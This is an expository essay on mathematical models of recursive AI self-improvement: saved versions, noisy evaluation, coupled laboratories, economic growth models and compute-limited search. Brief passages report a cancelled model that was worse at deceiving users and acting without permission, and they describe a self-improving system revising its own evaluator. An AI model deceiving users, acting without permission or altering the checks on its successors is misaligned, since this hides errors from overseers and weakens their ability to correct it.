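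The ordinary average of the factors can be above 1 while the line shrinks, as in the earlier example of a lineage whose fitness alternates. When the factors are random, a few very lucky lines keep the average across lines up. *Dynamical Optimization Theory of a Diversified Portfolio* states the general rule that this average always grows faster than the median.

Now suppose that each revision of an AI system raises its capability by 10% with probability 0.6 and lowers it by 10% with probability 0.4. If the developers keep every revision, the mean logarithm is

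0.6 ln 1.1 + 0.4 ln 0.9 ≈ 0.015

After 100 revisions, capability has typically grown by a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5. The average over many lines is higher, about 7.2, and around 6% of lines end up below where they started. A gain of 10% does not quite make up for a loss of 10%, so revisions must succeed more than 52.5% of the time for typical growth to be positive.

Real revisions can be close to that margin. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) examined logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own program, and found that a typical edit repaired about seven tasks and broke about six.

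Even a line with a negative mean logarithm does not die out in the sense of a branching process, because multiplying positive numbers never gives zero. A shrinking population of cells ends when the last cell dies, because cells come in whole numbers, but a bad AI system still exists and somebody can still revise it. The mean logarithm is a growth rate, not a chance of survival. Biologists have sometimes read it as a chance of survival for living populations, and *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* disputes the practice even there.

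### Saved versions

Developers do not have to keep a bad revision. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, so a laboratory can store the old file, test the new one and go back if the new one is worse. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases for at least as long as the company exists, partly so that it can make past models available again. Laboratories also reject finished versions, which leaves the models already in use no worse. OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

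Suppose the developers in the example detect every failure and revert it. A failed revision now multiplies capability by 1 instead of 0.9, so it adds nothing to the sum of logarithms. The mean logarithm rises from 0.015 to 0.6 ln 1.1, or about 0.057, and after 100 attempts capability has typically grown about 300-fold. The revisions are no better than before, so the increase from 4.5-fold to 300-fold comes entirely from discarding the bad ones. Reverting also removes the 52.5% threshold, because any steady chance of success, however small, now leads to growth.

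If developers save each version, a failed revision leaves them with the version they had before and the same chance of success on the next attempt. This is true even after ten failures in a row, which happen about once in 10,000 tries. In a Galton–Watson process with Poisson offspring and a mean of 1.1, by contrast, a third of founders leave no offspring, and their lines end permanently. For a line with saved versions, luck only affects how long progress takes. A tenfold gain takes 25 successful revisions, which will need about 42 attempts, give or take about five.

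A line can also stop improving forever. If good ideas run out so quickly that the nth attempt succeeds with a probability of only 1/n², the expected number of successes over endless attempts is about 1.6, and the successes eventually stop. But the line keeps the level it has reached. If someone later finds a new approach, progress resumes from that level, much as a breakthrough in Burtsev's model raises the ceiling and R along with it. A population that has died out needs a new founder and starts again from one individual.

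A laboratory can't recover the money and time it has spent. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) write of their own method for approving self-modifications that one can often go back to an earlier checkpoint, but can't recover the resources used since then or the opportunities that a different path would have offered. A developer can go bankrupt after a run of failures, which would end the attempts even though the last good version would still exist.

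### When evaluation is unreliable

All this assumes that the developers can tell a good revision from a bad one. Suppose instead that their test is wrong 20% of the time, so they discard a fifth of the good revisions and keep a fifth of the bad ones. The table shows the typical change in capability after 100 attempts when 60% of revisions are good, as before, and when only 10% are. Good revisions still add 10% and bad ones subtract 10%.

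| What the developers do | 60% of revisions good | 10% of revisions good |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every revision | × 4.5 | × 0.0002 |
| Use a test that is wrong 20% of the time | × 42 | × 0.32 |
| Use a perfect test | × 300 | × 2.6 |

When good revisions are common, a mediocre test is worth having, because it would have to be wrong more than 42% of the time to do worse than keeping every revision. When good revisions are rare, the same test does more harm than good, and capability falls by two-thirds while the developers believe they are selecting improvements. For capability to grow in that case, the test can be wrong at most about 9% of the time. Improvements probably become rarer as a system gets better, so a test that was good enough early on may later reduce capability, even though the test itself hasn't changed.

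ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, observed this kind of failure in small language models that revised their own instructions. The usual rule was to keep a revision if it raised the score on the same 40 problems. Scores on so few problems fluctuate by chance, so a long series of attempts will produce many lucky ones. In an experiment where no substantial improvement was available, models following this rule still adopted 13 to 21 revisions per run. Tests on a separate set of 120 problems showed that between 72% and 100% of these revisions brought no benefit, and the weakest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. When ZayxShawn required strong statistical evidence before each change, the models adopted almost no revisions.

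Wu and colleagues go further and limit the risk of error across the entire series of attempts. Their rule divides a fixed probability of error, for example 5%, among the attempts. With a probability of at least 95%, every revision that passes is then a real improvement on the chosen measure, so the line of versions never gets worse on it. They state that the rule does not guarantee any improvements, and a developer could avoid every error by rejecting all revisions.

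Such protection requires a lot of testing. Wu and colleagues give a number of observations that is enough for one simple test to detect a gain, and it grows with the inverse square of the gain. By their formula, an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point improvement in accuracy takes about 200,000 test questions on the first attempt and about 450,000 on the hundredth, because later attempts get smaller shares of the error budget. A ten-point gain needs a hundredth as many. More efficient tests may need fewer questions, but small gains will always be harder to tell from noise than large ones. A line whose improvements are getting smaller may therefore stall because recognising them would take more testing than is practical.

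A revision can also be better in one respect and worse in another. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the cancelled model was less lazy but worse about deceiving users and acting without permission. Whether such a version ranks above or below its predecessor depends on how the developers weigh these changes. The recurrence needs that judgement as an input because it gives each version only one level.

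Recursive self-improvement adds a further difficulty because the system may come to revise the test. Wu and colleagues exclude this, since their guarantee holds only if the evaluator, its data and the record of past errors lie in a protected layer that no revision can alter. Changing that layer needs a separate justification. If an AI system helps design the evaluation of its successors, a mistake in one version can make the next mistake harder to detect. The developers would then have no reason to go back to the old weights, even though they still had them.

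## The case for a network of coupled laboratories

A laboratory that has gone back to its old weights can still learn from its competitors by reading their papers, hiring their staff and building on software they have released. Its next version then depends partly on other laboratories' lines of versions, which a recurrence for a single line leaves out. If such borrowing is common enough, the unit that improves is the research system the laboratories form together, rather than any one laboratory's model.

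### Whether improvements stay inside one project

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued about this in late 2008. Hanson began with tools, saying that tool A aids tool B if people use A to improve B. These relations can form cycles, in which A aids B, B aids C and C aids A. When the cycles are short and the links strong, the tools improve together especially quickly, though these bursts usually end soon.

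Hanson then imagined a company, UberTool, that pushes a promising set of tools through such a burst and keeps the main improvements to itself. It stays closed until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance.

The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. The team did not take over anything, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. His tools don't seem to have made the team radically productive even at improving tools. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small insights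 usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

Hanson had made a more general argument on a mailing list. In *Two draft papers*, he pointed out that a person shares ideas within their own head far more easily than with anybody else, yet most innovation comes from ideas that people share, because one person innovates far more slowly than the whole economy. An AI that improves in isolation would therefore need an enormous advantage in sharing ideas internally.

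Hanson listed factors that affect whether one competitor pulls away from the rest, including earlier wins that make later wins easier, which widen the gap, and information leaks and shared technical standards, which narrow it. Yudkowsky agreed with much of this account and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought recursivity and the advantage from earlier wins explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson answered that he saw no reason for AIs to gain more from earlier wins than human tool-builders do.

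Neither denied that improvements could build on one another, but they disagreed about where this feedback would occur. *New report*, the announcement of Yudkowsky's 2013 report on the subject, still lists as a question whether to expect a "local" explosion in one project or a "global" one across the whole economy.

### A reproduction matrix

Burtsev puts both possibilities into one model. For a single developer, the reproduction number R determines whether a small lead grows or fades. With several laboratories, a lead at one of them (still measured against where it would otherwise have been, not against its rivals) can also help the others, because they read its papers, reuse its software, recruit from the same labour market or have access to the same models. Burtsev therefore replaces R with a table:

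K(i, j) = g(i, j)/σ(i)

Here g(i, j) is the proportional gain in laboratory i's research productivity per unit of lead at laboratory j, and σ(i) is the rate at which problems get harder for laboratory i. The diagonal entries, K(i, i), are the laboratories' own reproduction numbers, and the other entries measure transfer between laboratories. The network's growth factor is the spectral radius of the table, which is its largest eigenvalue when no entry is negative. Leads grow if this factor is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

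Take two laboratories, each with 0.7 on the diagonal and 0.4 for what it gains from the other:

| | From A | From B |
|---|---|---|
| To A | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| To B | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Alone, either laboratory would lose 30% of any lead in each development cycle, and after ten cycles only 3% would remain. If both have a lead of 1, however, each has 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 after one cycle, and the leads go on growing by 10% a cycle. (Applying the table once per cycle assumes the fast-research limit described above.)

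Now suppose that only A starts with a lead.

| Cycle | Lead at A | Lead at B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 2.59 |

A's lead over where it would otherwise have been shrinks for two cycles before it begins to grow, so anyone watching only A would at first conclude that the effect was dying away. The gap between the two laboratories shrinks by 70% every cycle. By the tenth cycle, both are well ahead of where they would have been, and A has almost no advantage over B. Together the laboratories amplify improvements, as Yudkowsky expected a single project to do, and they end up sharing the gains, as Hanson expected.

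Each laboratory has to learn from the other. If B learned from A but A learned nothing from B, A's lead would shrink by 30% a cycle, and B's would eventually shrink at the same rate, however much B learned from A. When two laboratories are each below 1, the pair passes the threshold only if the product of their transfers exceeds the product of their shortfalls from 1. The pair in the example passes because 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which is greater than 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. This calculation illustrates Hanson's point about cycles, that a chain of tools cannot sustain itself unless it leads back to its start.

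The number of laboratories matters too, because each one contributes to the others' progress, rather than because each is another independent chance of success. Suppose every laboratory has a diagonal entry of 0.7 and gains only 0.05 from each of the others. Seven laboratories together have a growth factor of exactly 1, and an eighth raises it to 1.05. This assumes the eighth finds things the other seven haven't. The more laboratories duplicate one another's work, the less each new one adds.

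### Three invented networks

Burtsev works through three networks to show how the parts interact, again with numbers that he chose for illustration.

In the closed network, the leading laboratory starts at the threshold, with 1.00 on the diagonal, and little passes between it and the other two. In the open network, all three laboratories are below 1 on their own, but transfer between them is strong. The third scenario is a competition between blocs. Each bloc is below 1 on its own, but transfer between the leaders brings the growth factor to about 1.15. The table gives the time until the first laboratory or bloc in each network reaches Burtsev's markers for human-level AI and superintelligence. Effort is relative to his single-developer scenario, shown in the last row.

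| Scenario | Research effort | Delay (years) | Years to human-level AI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.4 | 16.5 |
| Open exchange | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.8 | 12.6 |
| Competing blocs | 1.2 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 13.4 |
| Single developer | 1.0 | 0.5 | 12.9 | 24.7 |

The blocs' closed laboratories put in 50% more effort than the open laboratories and reach human-level AI first, but the open laboratories overtake them before superintelligence. As with a single developer, more effort speeds up research without bringing it closer to the threshold. The open laboratories put in less effort and have a longer delay, both of which slow them down, so only the entries in their matrix can explain why they reach superintelligence sooner.

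The size of the time difference means very little, because Burtsev chose the entries. The network does not account for all of the improvement over the single developer. The single developer starts with a reproduction number of 0.75 and the leading closed laboratory starts with 1.00, so the laboratory would be ahead even with no neighbours. The open scenario also assumes that laboratories can share a great deal without reducing their own efforts, but companies that expect rivals to copy their results might invest less in getting them.

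### The same matrix in a branching process

A branching process with several types of individual also has a table of averages, like the one above for insights and tweaks. Suppose the individuals are improvements and each one's type is the laboratory where it occurs. An improvement at A produces on average 0.7 further improvements at A and 0.4 at B, and an improvement at B produces 0.7 at B and 0.4 at A. The expected numbers of improvements then follow the same arithmetic as the leads, including the growth factor of 1.1.

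The laboratories are not individuals in this process, because they don't reproduce and there are always two of them. Adding a laboratory adds a row and a column to the table, whereas adding a founder adds a family to the population and leaves the table unchanged.

The averages do not determine whether a line of improvements survives. Consider three ways of arriving at the same table.

- Each improvement leads to exactly one other, at its own laboratory with probability 0.7 and at the other with probability 0.3, and there is a 10% chance of one more at the other laboratory. The line never dies out.
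- The numbers at the two laboratories are independent and follow Poisson distributions with means of 0.7 and 0.4. A line that starts with one improvement dies out with a probability of 82%.
- Nine improvements in ten lead to nothing, and the tenth leads to seven at its own laboratory and four at the other. The line dies out with a probability of 98%.

To calculate these risks, a modeller needs a generating function for each laboratory. In the Poisson case, the chance q(A) that a line founded at A dies out satisfies

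q(A) = e^(0.7(q(A) − 1) + 0.4(q(B) − 1))

and a matching equation holds for q(B). Since the laboratories are alike, q(A) = q(B), and the pair of equations reduces to the one for a single population with an offspring mean of 1.1.

Burtsev's matrix omits this information, because a lead can fade but cannot die out. The matrix's entries determine whether leads grow on average, but not which of the three cases holds. The averages are also the same whether the laboratories have good and bad luck separately or together.

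### The economists' version

Economists reach a similar threshold by another route. They treat ideas as something that researchers produce, as a factory produces goods. The version in Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, is, with some letters changed,

dA/dt = θ A^φ F(E, L)^λ

A is the quality of a laboratory's algorithms, E its computing power for experiments and L its research labour. F combines E and L into research effort, and θ sets the scale. The exponent λ allows for researchers getting in one another's way, as in the equation Ord discusses. φ corresponds to 1 − β in that equation, so ideas become harder to find if φ is below 1.

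The feedback comes in through labour. Once an AI system can do everything a human researcher does,

L = H + AI/c

where H is the number of human researchers, I is the computing power for running AI systems, and c is the amount that one AI researcher needed at the start. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

Whether this produces an explosion depends on how well labour can replace experiments, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, for example by designing experiments more carefully. Growth then accelerates without limit if φ + λ is above 1. Ord uses the same condition for a singularity, in different notation. If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed stock of computing power caps research effort however many AI researchers there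 are, and growth explodes only if φ alone is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find a φ above 1 fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

With invented values of 0.4 for φ and 0.8 for λ, each doubling of A eventually raises the growth rate by about 15% if labour can replace experiments, and lowers it by about 34% if labour cannot.

Most work in this tradition does not model individual laboratories. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), for example, treats the whole field as a single researcher who gets better at the work. It compares growth in the efficiency of AI software in general, which it estimates doubles about every six months, with growth in the number of researchers. It finds that efficiency has probably grown faster than research effort, which in its model means that the feedback is strong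 enough to overcome diminishing returns.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network of economic sectors rather than laboratories. Research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, and higher output funds more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. Slow sectors can hold the others back, but according to Davidson and colleagues this doesn't change the result if automation spreads through tasks fast enough.

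*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how to measure such loops. Each link in a loop has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. The loop's strength is the product of its elasticities. If a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raised capability by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capability raised the rate of discovery by 0.8%, the loop's strength would be 0.4. When several quantities build up at once, the elasticities form a matrix with rows for algorithmic efficiency, data and three uses of computing power (training, experiments and running AI researchers). Progress accelerates by itself if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1. The mathematics is close to Burtsev's, with inputs to research in place of laboratories.

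They also roughly estimate the strength of the loop that runs through algorithms alone. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so 1% more effort has gone with about 1% more efficiency. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, and find that it rises by about 0.065 points for each 1% gain in efficiency. The loop then reaches a strength of 1 if one extra point makes research about 15% more productive. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude had made them four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% per point, which gives the loop a strength of a little under 0.6.

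They expect the figure to rise, because newer models help researchers much more than older ones did. METR, where two of the team work, calls the calibration "very loose" and says the most uncertain link is the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress. The team had to rely on the engineers' survey to estimate that effect.

Acceleration can also be brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI systems help improve only one of them. Even if they reduce that process's use of computing power to zero, the total only halves. Cunningham and colleagues call such a brief acceleration a growth spurt.

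### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to find out whether labour can replace computing power. They collected wages, staff numbers and computing costs for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year. Over that time computing power became far cheaper relative to wages. If laboratories respond by using much more computing power per employee, labour and computing power are probably good substitutes.

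The simplest version of the analysis suggests this, giving an elasticity of 2.58, well above 1. Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which research depends on the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest models, and got an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

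The two versions disagree because the price of experiments falls in one and rises in the other. Computing power became cheaper per unit, but the largest models grew so fast that an experiment at their scale became more expensive, even relative to wages. Meanwhile, laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on computing power. A buyer who spends a larger share on something as its price falls is using it to replace other things, but one who does so as its price rises probably can't do without it.

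It is hard to choose between them. Allowing for the size of the largest models changed the estimate completely, which should not have happened if computing power as such were what mattered. But the version with large experiments rests on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing in most years, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, the number of large experiments a laboratory can run never changes, although it is one of the two inputs whose effects they want to separate. The simpler version is also fragile, since its estimate fell from above 1 to 0.89 when they calculated computing prices differently.

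This is a first attempt with four companies and 27 observations, so it is weak evidence about which version is right. It also does not measure coupling. In the equation, each laboratory builds on its own algorithms, and no term represents what it learns from the other three.

### What a total leaves out

Models of this kind combine the work of a few leading companies into one total, which does not show which company is ahead or how much depends on each. This is the most serious objection to them as descriptions of self-improvement, because two networks can have the same growth factor and very different futures. In the example with 0.7 and 0.4, the factor is 1.1 and any gap between the laboratories closes. If two laboratories share nothing and have reproduction numbers of 1.1 and 0.5, the factor is again 1.1, but after twenty cycles the stronger laboratory's lead has grown almost sevenfold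 and the weaker one's has vanished. The growth factor therefore cannot settle the argument between Hanson and Yudkowsky, which was about which of these outcomes to expect.

The totals can also mislead about a single company. When the two coupled laboratories advance together, each one's lead grows by 10% a cycle. An analyst who fitted a model to either would find a reproduction number of 1.1 and conclude that the laboratory could keep going by itself, even though its reproduction number alone is only 0.7. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues could mislead in a similar way. It takes the growth of algorithmic efficiency from the whole field, including whatever laboratories learned from one another, and applies the resulting threshold to Anthropic. If much of Anthropic's progress comes from elsewhere, the company would need more than 15% a point to accelerate in isolation.

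The modellers have a partial reply. Burtsev's full matrix keeps the laboratories separate, and only the single-number summary merges them. Cunningham and colleagues point out that their model can describe one company as well as a whole economy. In the company version, output is revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and they think this loop is clearly operating already. They also warn that small differences in skill between companies could become large differences in power during an acceleration. But neither version can show an improvement passing from one laboratory to another and back, because the first includes only one company and the second does not represent individual companies.

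The difference would matter to anyone trying to slow the process. In the economists' equation, removing half the researchers and half the computers slows progress but does not move the threshold, which depends only on the exponents and the elasticity of substitution. In the coupled pair, closing one laboratory, or just stopping the exchange between the two, lowers the growth factor from 1.1 to 0.7. If one laboratory's growth factor is above 1 without the exchange, stopping the exchange will not bring it below 1.

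Nobody has yet measured the entries that would distinguish these cases. Burtsev lists the transfer of improvements between organisations among the quantities that researchers still need to estimate. The data that Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish, such as staff numbers, spending and the computing power used for experiments, would help to estimate the diagonal entries. To estimate the other entries, researchers would have to trace which of a laboratory's improvements began at another one.

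## The case for describing self-improvement as a search under a compute budget

A laboratory usually tries many changes that fail before it finds an improvement. One can describe self-improvement as a search through possible changes. An AI system or a person proposes variants of the current system, a test scores them, and developers keep the best and make the next variants from those. Progress then depends on the scoring rule, which determines which variants survive, and on computing power, which limits the number of variants.

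Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, study a common form of this search, in which a language model proposes changes to a program and an automatic test scores the results. They count the budget, C, in calls to the model. If the search runs for T rounds and makes N variants in each, then

C = T × N

A search with a budget of C variants can make them all in one round and keep the best, or make one per round and follow a single line of versions.

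### What sets the number of variants

In a Galton–Watson process, success enlarges the population because each extra offspring can also reproduce. But in a search with a budget of 100 variants per round, the next round has 100 variants however good the current ones are. If developers make all the new variants from the best current one, that variant has 100 offspring and the other 99 have none. The mean number of offspring is exactly 1, regardless of how well the search is going.

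The variants don't reproduce independently either. The number of offspring a variant leaves depends on how it ranks against the others, so a good variant leaves less computing power for the others. Saved versions also keep bad luck from ending the search, as they do with a single line.

Success can still raise the compute budget by increasing revenue and making algorithms more efficient. But these gains expand the search as a whole, and people decide how to divide them among the variants. In a nuclear chain reaction, by contrast, each fission releases new neutrons without anyone allocating them.

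A limited budget has one theoretical advantage. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, with no limits on proposals or evaluation, no computable procedure can both reject every change that fails to improve a system and find every change that succeeds. It also shows that checking every proposal is enough when the number of proposals is known and finite and evaluation is bounded. The guarantee covers only improvement on the chosen score, which may not measure what the developers want. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, finds that self-improvement works reliably when the results are checked against an external signal. Judgements about what to work on and what counts as better are much harder to check.

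### Progress as the best of many draws

Economists described research as a search long before AI systems took part in it. *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) treats applied research as drawing techniques at random from a distribution and keeping the best one. Evenson and Kislev took the idea from the history of sugarcane breeding. A research station in Barbados grew seedlings from random crossings and released ten important varieties between 1902 and 1912, but only one between 1914 and 1928. In 1929 it began crossing plants deliberately for desired traits, and this programme produced 14 important varieties in ten years. The breeders tested about 1,800 seedlings for each of the first five successes and 2,700 for each of the next nine. In the same decade, the old programme of random crossings needed 13,000 seedlings per success.

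The mathematics is short. If F(x) is the probability that one draw is no better than x, then the probability that n independent draws are all no better than x is F(x) multiplied by itself n times. For an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the expected best of n draws is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

This is about 2.9 for ten draws, 5.2 for a hundred and 7.5 for a thousand, so each tenfold increase in the number of draws adds only about 2.3. These are the logarithmic returns of Yudkowsky's "intelligence fizzle", which rests on the claim that most search spaces are exponentially large and the easy finds soon run out.

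A draw is useful only if it beats the technique already in use. As that technique improves, the expected gain from another trial shrinks until it no longer covers the cost, and Evenson and Kislev show that the search then stops permanently. In their model, basic research can prevent this by moving the whole distribution upwards. If the distribution rises at a steady rate, technology eventually improves at the same rate, however many trials applied researchers run. Suppose the exponential distribution above moves up by 0.1 a year. By Evenson and Kislev's formula, increasing the number of trials from one a year to ten eventually raises the level of technology by about 2.3, but long-run growth remains 0.1 a year.

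In self-improvement, an AI system that only runs trials faster gives a temporary boost, as the applied researchers do. For the gains to continue, each better system must also propose better variants, which would shift the distribution of variants.

Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, used the same approach to explain why patents had not kept pace with the number of researchers. Among the first n draws from any continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so the latest sets a record with probability 1/n. On average, the first hundred draws contain about 5 records and the first million only about 14. A steady flow of records therefore requires research effort that grows exponentially. American data fit this pattern, since research employment grew sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant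 (Kortum, 1997, *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*).

For productivity to grow steadily as well, each record must beat the previous one by a constant percentage on average. In Kortum's 1994 model, this requires techniques to be drawn from a Pareto distribution, whose long upper tail keeps very good techniques from becoming vanishingly rare. Productivity then rises as a power of all the research done so far, and econometric estimates of the exponent are mostly below 0.1. With an exponent of 0.1, doubling productivity takes about a thousand times as much accumulated research. Kortum left out the possibility that a success shifts the distribution for later researchers, and suggested adding it in future work. This omission is serious for self-improvement, because the feedback consists of such shifts.

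Jones (2023), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, shows that the Pareto distribution is unnecessary if researchers draw combinations of ideas and the number of possible combinations roughly doubles with each added idea. Ten ideas can make 1,023 combinations, and twenty can make over a million. If the quality of each combination follows the exponential distribution above, going from ten ideas to twenty raises the expected best from 7.5 to 14.4. Quality then grows about in proportion to the number of ideas, so exponential growth in ideas gives exponential growth in quality. But testing combinations uses compute, and the number of tests would have to grow as fast as the number of combinations unless an AI system could discard most of the bad ones without running them.

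### Breadth against depth

In Kortum's model, every draw comes from the same fixed distribution, so it makes no difference whether a technique descends from an earlier one. When a search builds on its own results, descent matters more than the number of draws.

Suppose the quality of variants follows a normal distribution. The expected best of n draws has no simple formula, as *Stochastic models of Jaya and semi-steady-state Jaya algorithms* (2022) notes, but a computer can calculate it. It is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for 10 draws, 2.5 for 100, and 3.2 for 1,000. The table compares ways to allocate 100 trials, with gains in units of the initial standard deviation.

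| How the search uses 100 trials | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| One round of 100 | 2.5 |
| Ten rounds of 10, all drawn from the original distribution | 2.5 |
| Ten rounds of 10, each starting from the last best | 15.4 |
| The same, but the spread of variants halves every round | 3.1 |
| A hundred rounds of 1, keeping a variant only if it is better | 39.9 |

The gain of 15 depends on two conditions. Each round must start from the best version so far, so that new variants scatter around that level. The spread must also stay as wide around the tenth version as it was around the original, so that the gains don't shrink. If the spread narrows by more than about 61% per round, a single round of 100 does better.

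If the variants in a round can run at the same time, ten trials gain 1.5 per round in the time that one trial gains 0.4, and a hundred rounds take ten times as long as ten rounds. A developer with plenty of chips and little time should therefore test many variants per round, even though the last row seems to favour a single line.

Xing and colleagues measured the trade-off on three geometry problems, with budgets of up to 512 calls. With 128 calls to a model of 8 billion parameters, the best division into rounds beat a single round by 0.12 on packing 26 circles and by 0.10 on spacing out 16 points, on a scale where the best published result is 1. They picked the best division after seeing the results, which probably exaggerates these gains. Packing circles went best with many rounds, although a wide range of divisions did nearly as well, while spacing points went best with a balance between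 rounds and variants.

Their explanation is that each problem has one good family of solutions, which the model proposes more often for some problems than for others. When the model rarely proposes that family, a broad first round raises the chance that at least one variant belongs to it, and later rounds can refine that variant. Without such a start, a long line may improve the wrong kind of solution and get stuck. Several of the lines that ran for 512 rounds did stall at low scores, which never happens in the normal example.

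Xing and colleagues ran ten lines and kept shifting model calls towards the more promising ones. Average scores were 12.3% higher than with the strongest method that divides a population into separate islands. The model and the test were the same, so the increase came from how the calls were allocated.

*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) tested three search strategies on five tasks and found that the best way to divide a compute budget between starting points and rounds depended on the strategy, the task and the size of the budget. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with one starting point was the best with forty.

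Testing also uses up the budget. If luck in the test varies as much as real quality does, testing 100 variants once each and picking the highest score gives an expected real gain of 1.8, compared with 1.5 for testing 10 variants ten times each. If luck varies three times as much as quality, the gains are 0.8 and 1.1, so it is better to test fewer variants more times. *AdaEva* (2026) reports a similar reversal in practice. Testing each candidate on only one instance gave the fastest progress on packing items into bins and on planning short routes. On a varied set of numerical optimization problems, the same strategy scored only 0.20, while every other strategy scored above 0.33.

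### A population of fixed size

A search can also keep many variants in every round. *Brunet-Derrida behavior of branching-selection particle systems on the line* (Bérard and Gouéré, 2008) proves, for a model of such a search, that a larger population improves only slightly faster. The model has N individuals, whose positions on a line can stand for quality. In each generation, two offspring replace each individual, and each offspring takes an independent random step from its parent's position. Only the best N of the 2N offspring survive.

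The population moves along the line at a steady average speed. As N grows, this speed rises towards a limit, and for large N the shortfall is approximately

χ/(ln N)²

where χ is a constant that depends on the distribution of steps. Éric Brunet and Bernard Derrida had found this slow approach earlier, in simulations and by an informal argument. A population of N individuals cannot contain a fraction of an individual smaller than 1/N, so it lacks the extremely thin leading edge that an infinite population would have, and that edge pulls the rest forward.

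If the steps are normal with a standard deviation of 1, Bérard and Gouéré's formulas give a limiting speed of √(2 ln 2), or about 1.18 per generation, and a χ of about 5.8. A single line that keeps the better of two offspring gains 0.56 per generation, so even an infinite population advances only about twice as fast. A population of a million would have to grow to about 300 million to halve the gap between its speed and the limit.

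*Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (2025) explains that the limit is also the speed of a population that reproduces without selection. If each member has two offspring and none die, a single founder has about a million billion descendants after fifty generations. Over the long run, the best of them advances only slightly faster than a population held at a million. So the explosive growth of a branching process matters much less for the quality of the best system than one would expect from the number of descendants.

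These results require very large steps to be extremely rare. The exact correction also depends on the model. In *Finite-size corrections to the speed of a branching-selection process*, Comets and Cortines (2015) study a related population whose random steps have an upper limit. They find that the correction depends on how likely steps near that limit are.

The individuals in Bérard and Gouéré's model differ only in their current position, so there is little reason to keep a population. In each generation of 100 trials, fifty individuals with two offspring each gain less than 1.18, while a search that makes all 100 variants from the current best gains 2.5. Keeping weaker variants helps only if some of them have better descendants than the current leader does.

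### Harris's tree of programs

Kenneth Harris's model from April 2026, the directed tree on which no program appears twice, represents such differences. A design matrix, Q, describes what the programs propose. Its entry Q(n, m) is the probability that a successor designed by program m is program n, so the probabilities for each parent add up to 1. Harris assumes that people cannot control these probabilities, because a program proposes whatever its code produces, but they do control each program's fitness, f(m), through the computing power they allot to it.

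If y(m) is the abundance of program m in one generation, the abundance of its possible successor n in the next is

y(n) = Q(n, m) × f(m) × y(m)

Suppose the original program has a fitness of 1 and is equally likely to design A or B. A has a fitness of 2, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. B has a fitness of only 0.5, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5.

| Generation | Abundance of A's line | Abundance of B's line | B's share |
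|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 36% |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 56% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 6.41 | 86% |

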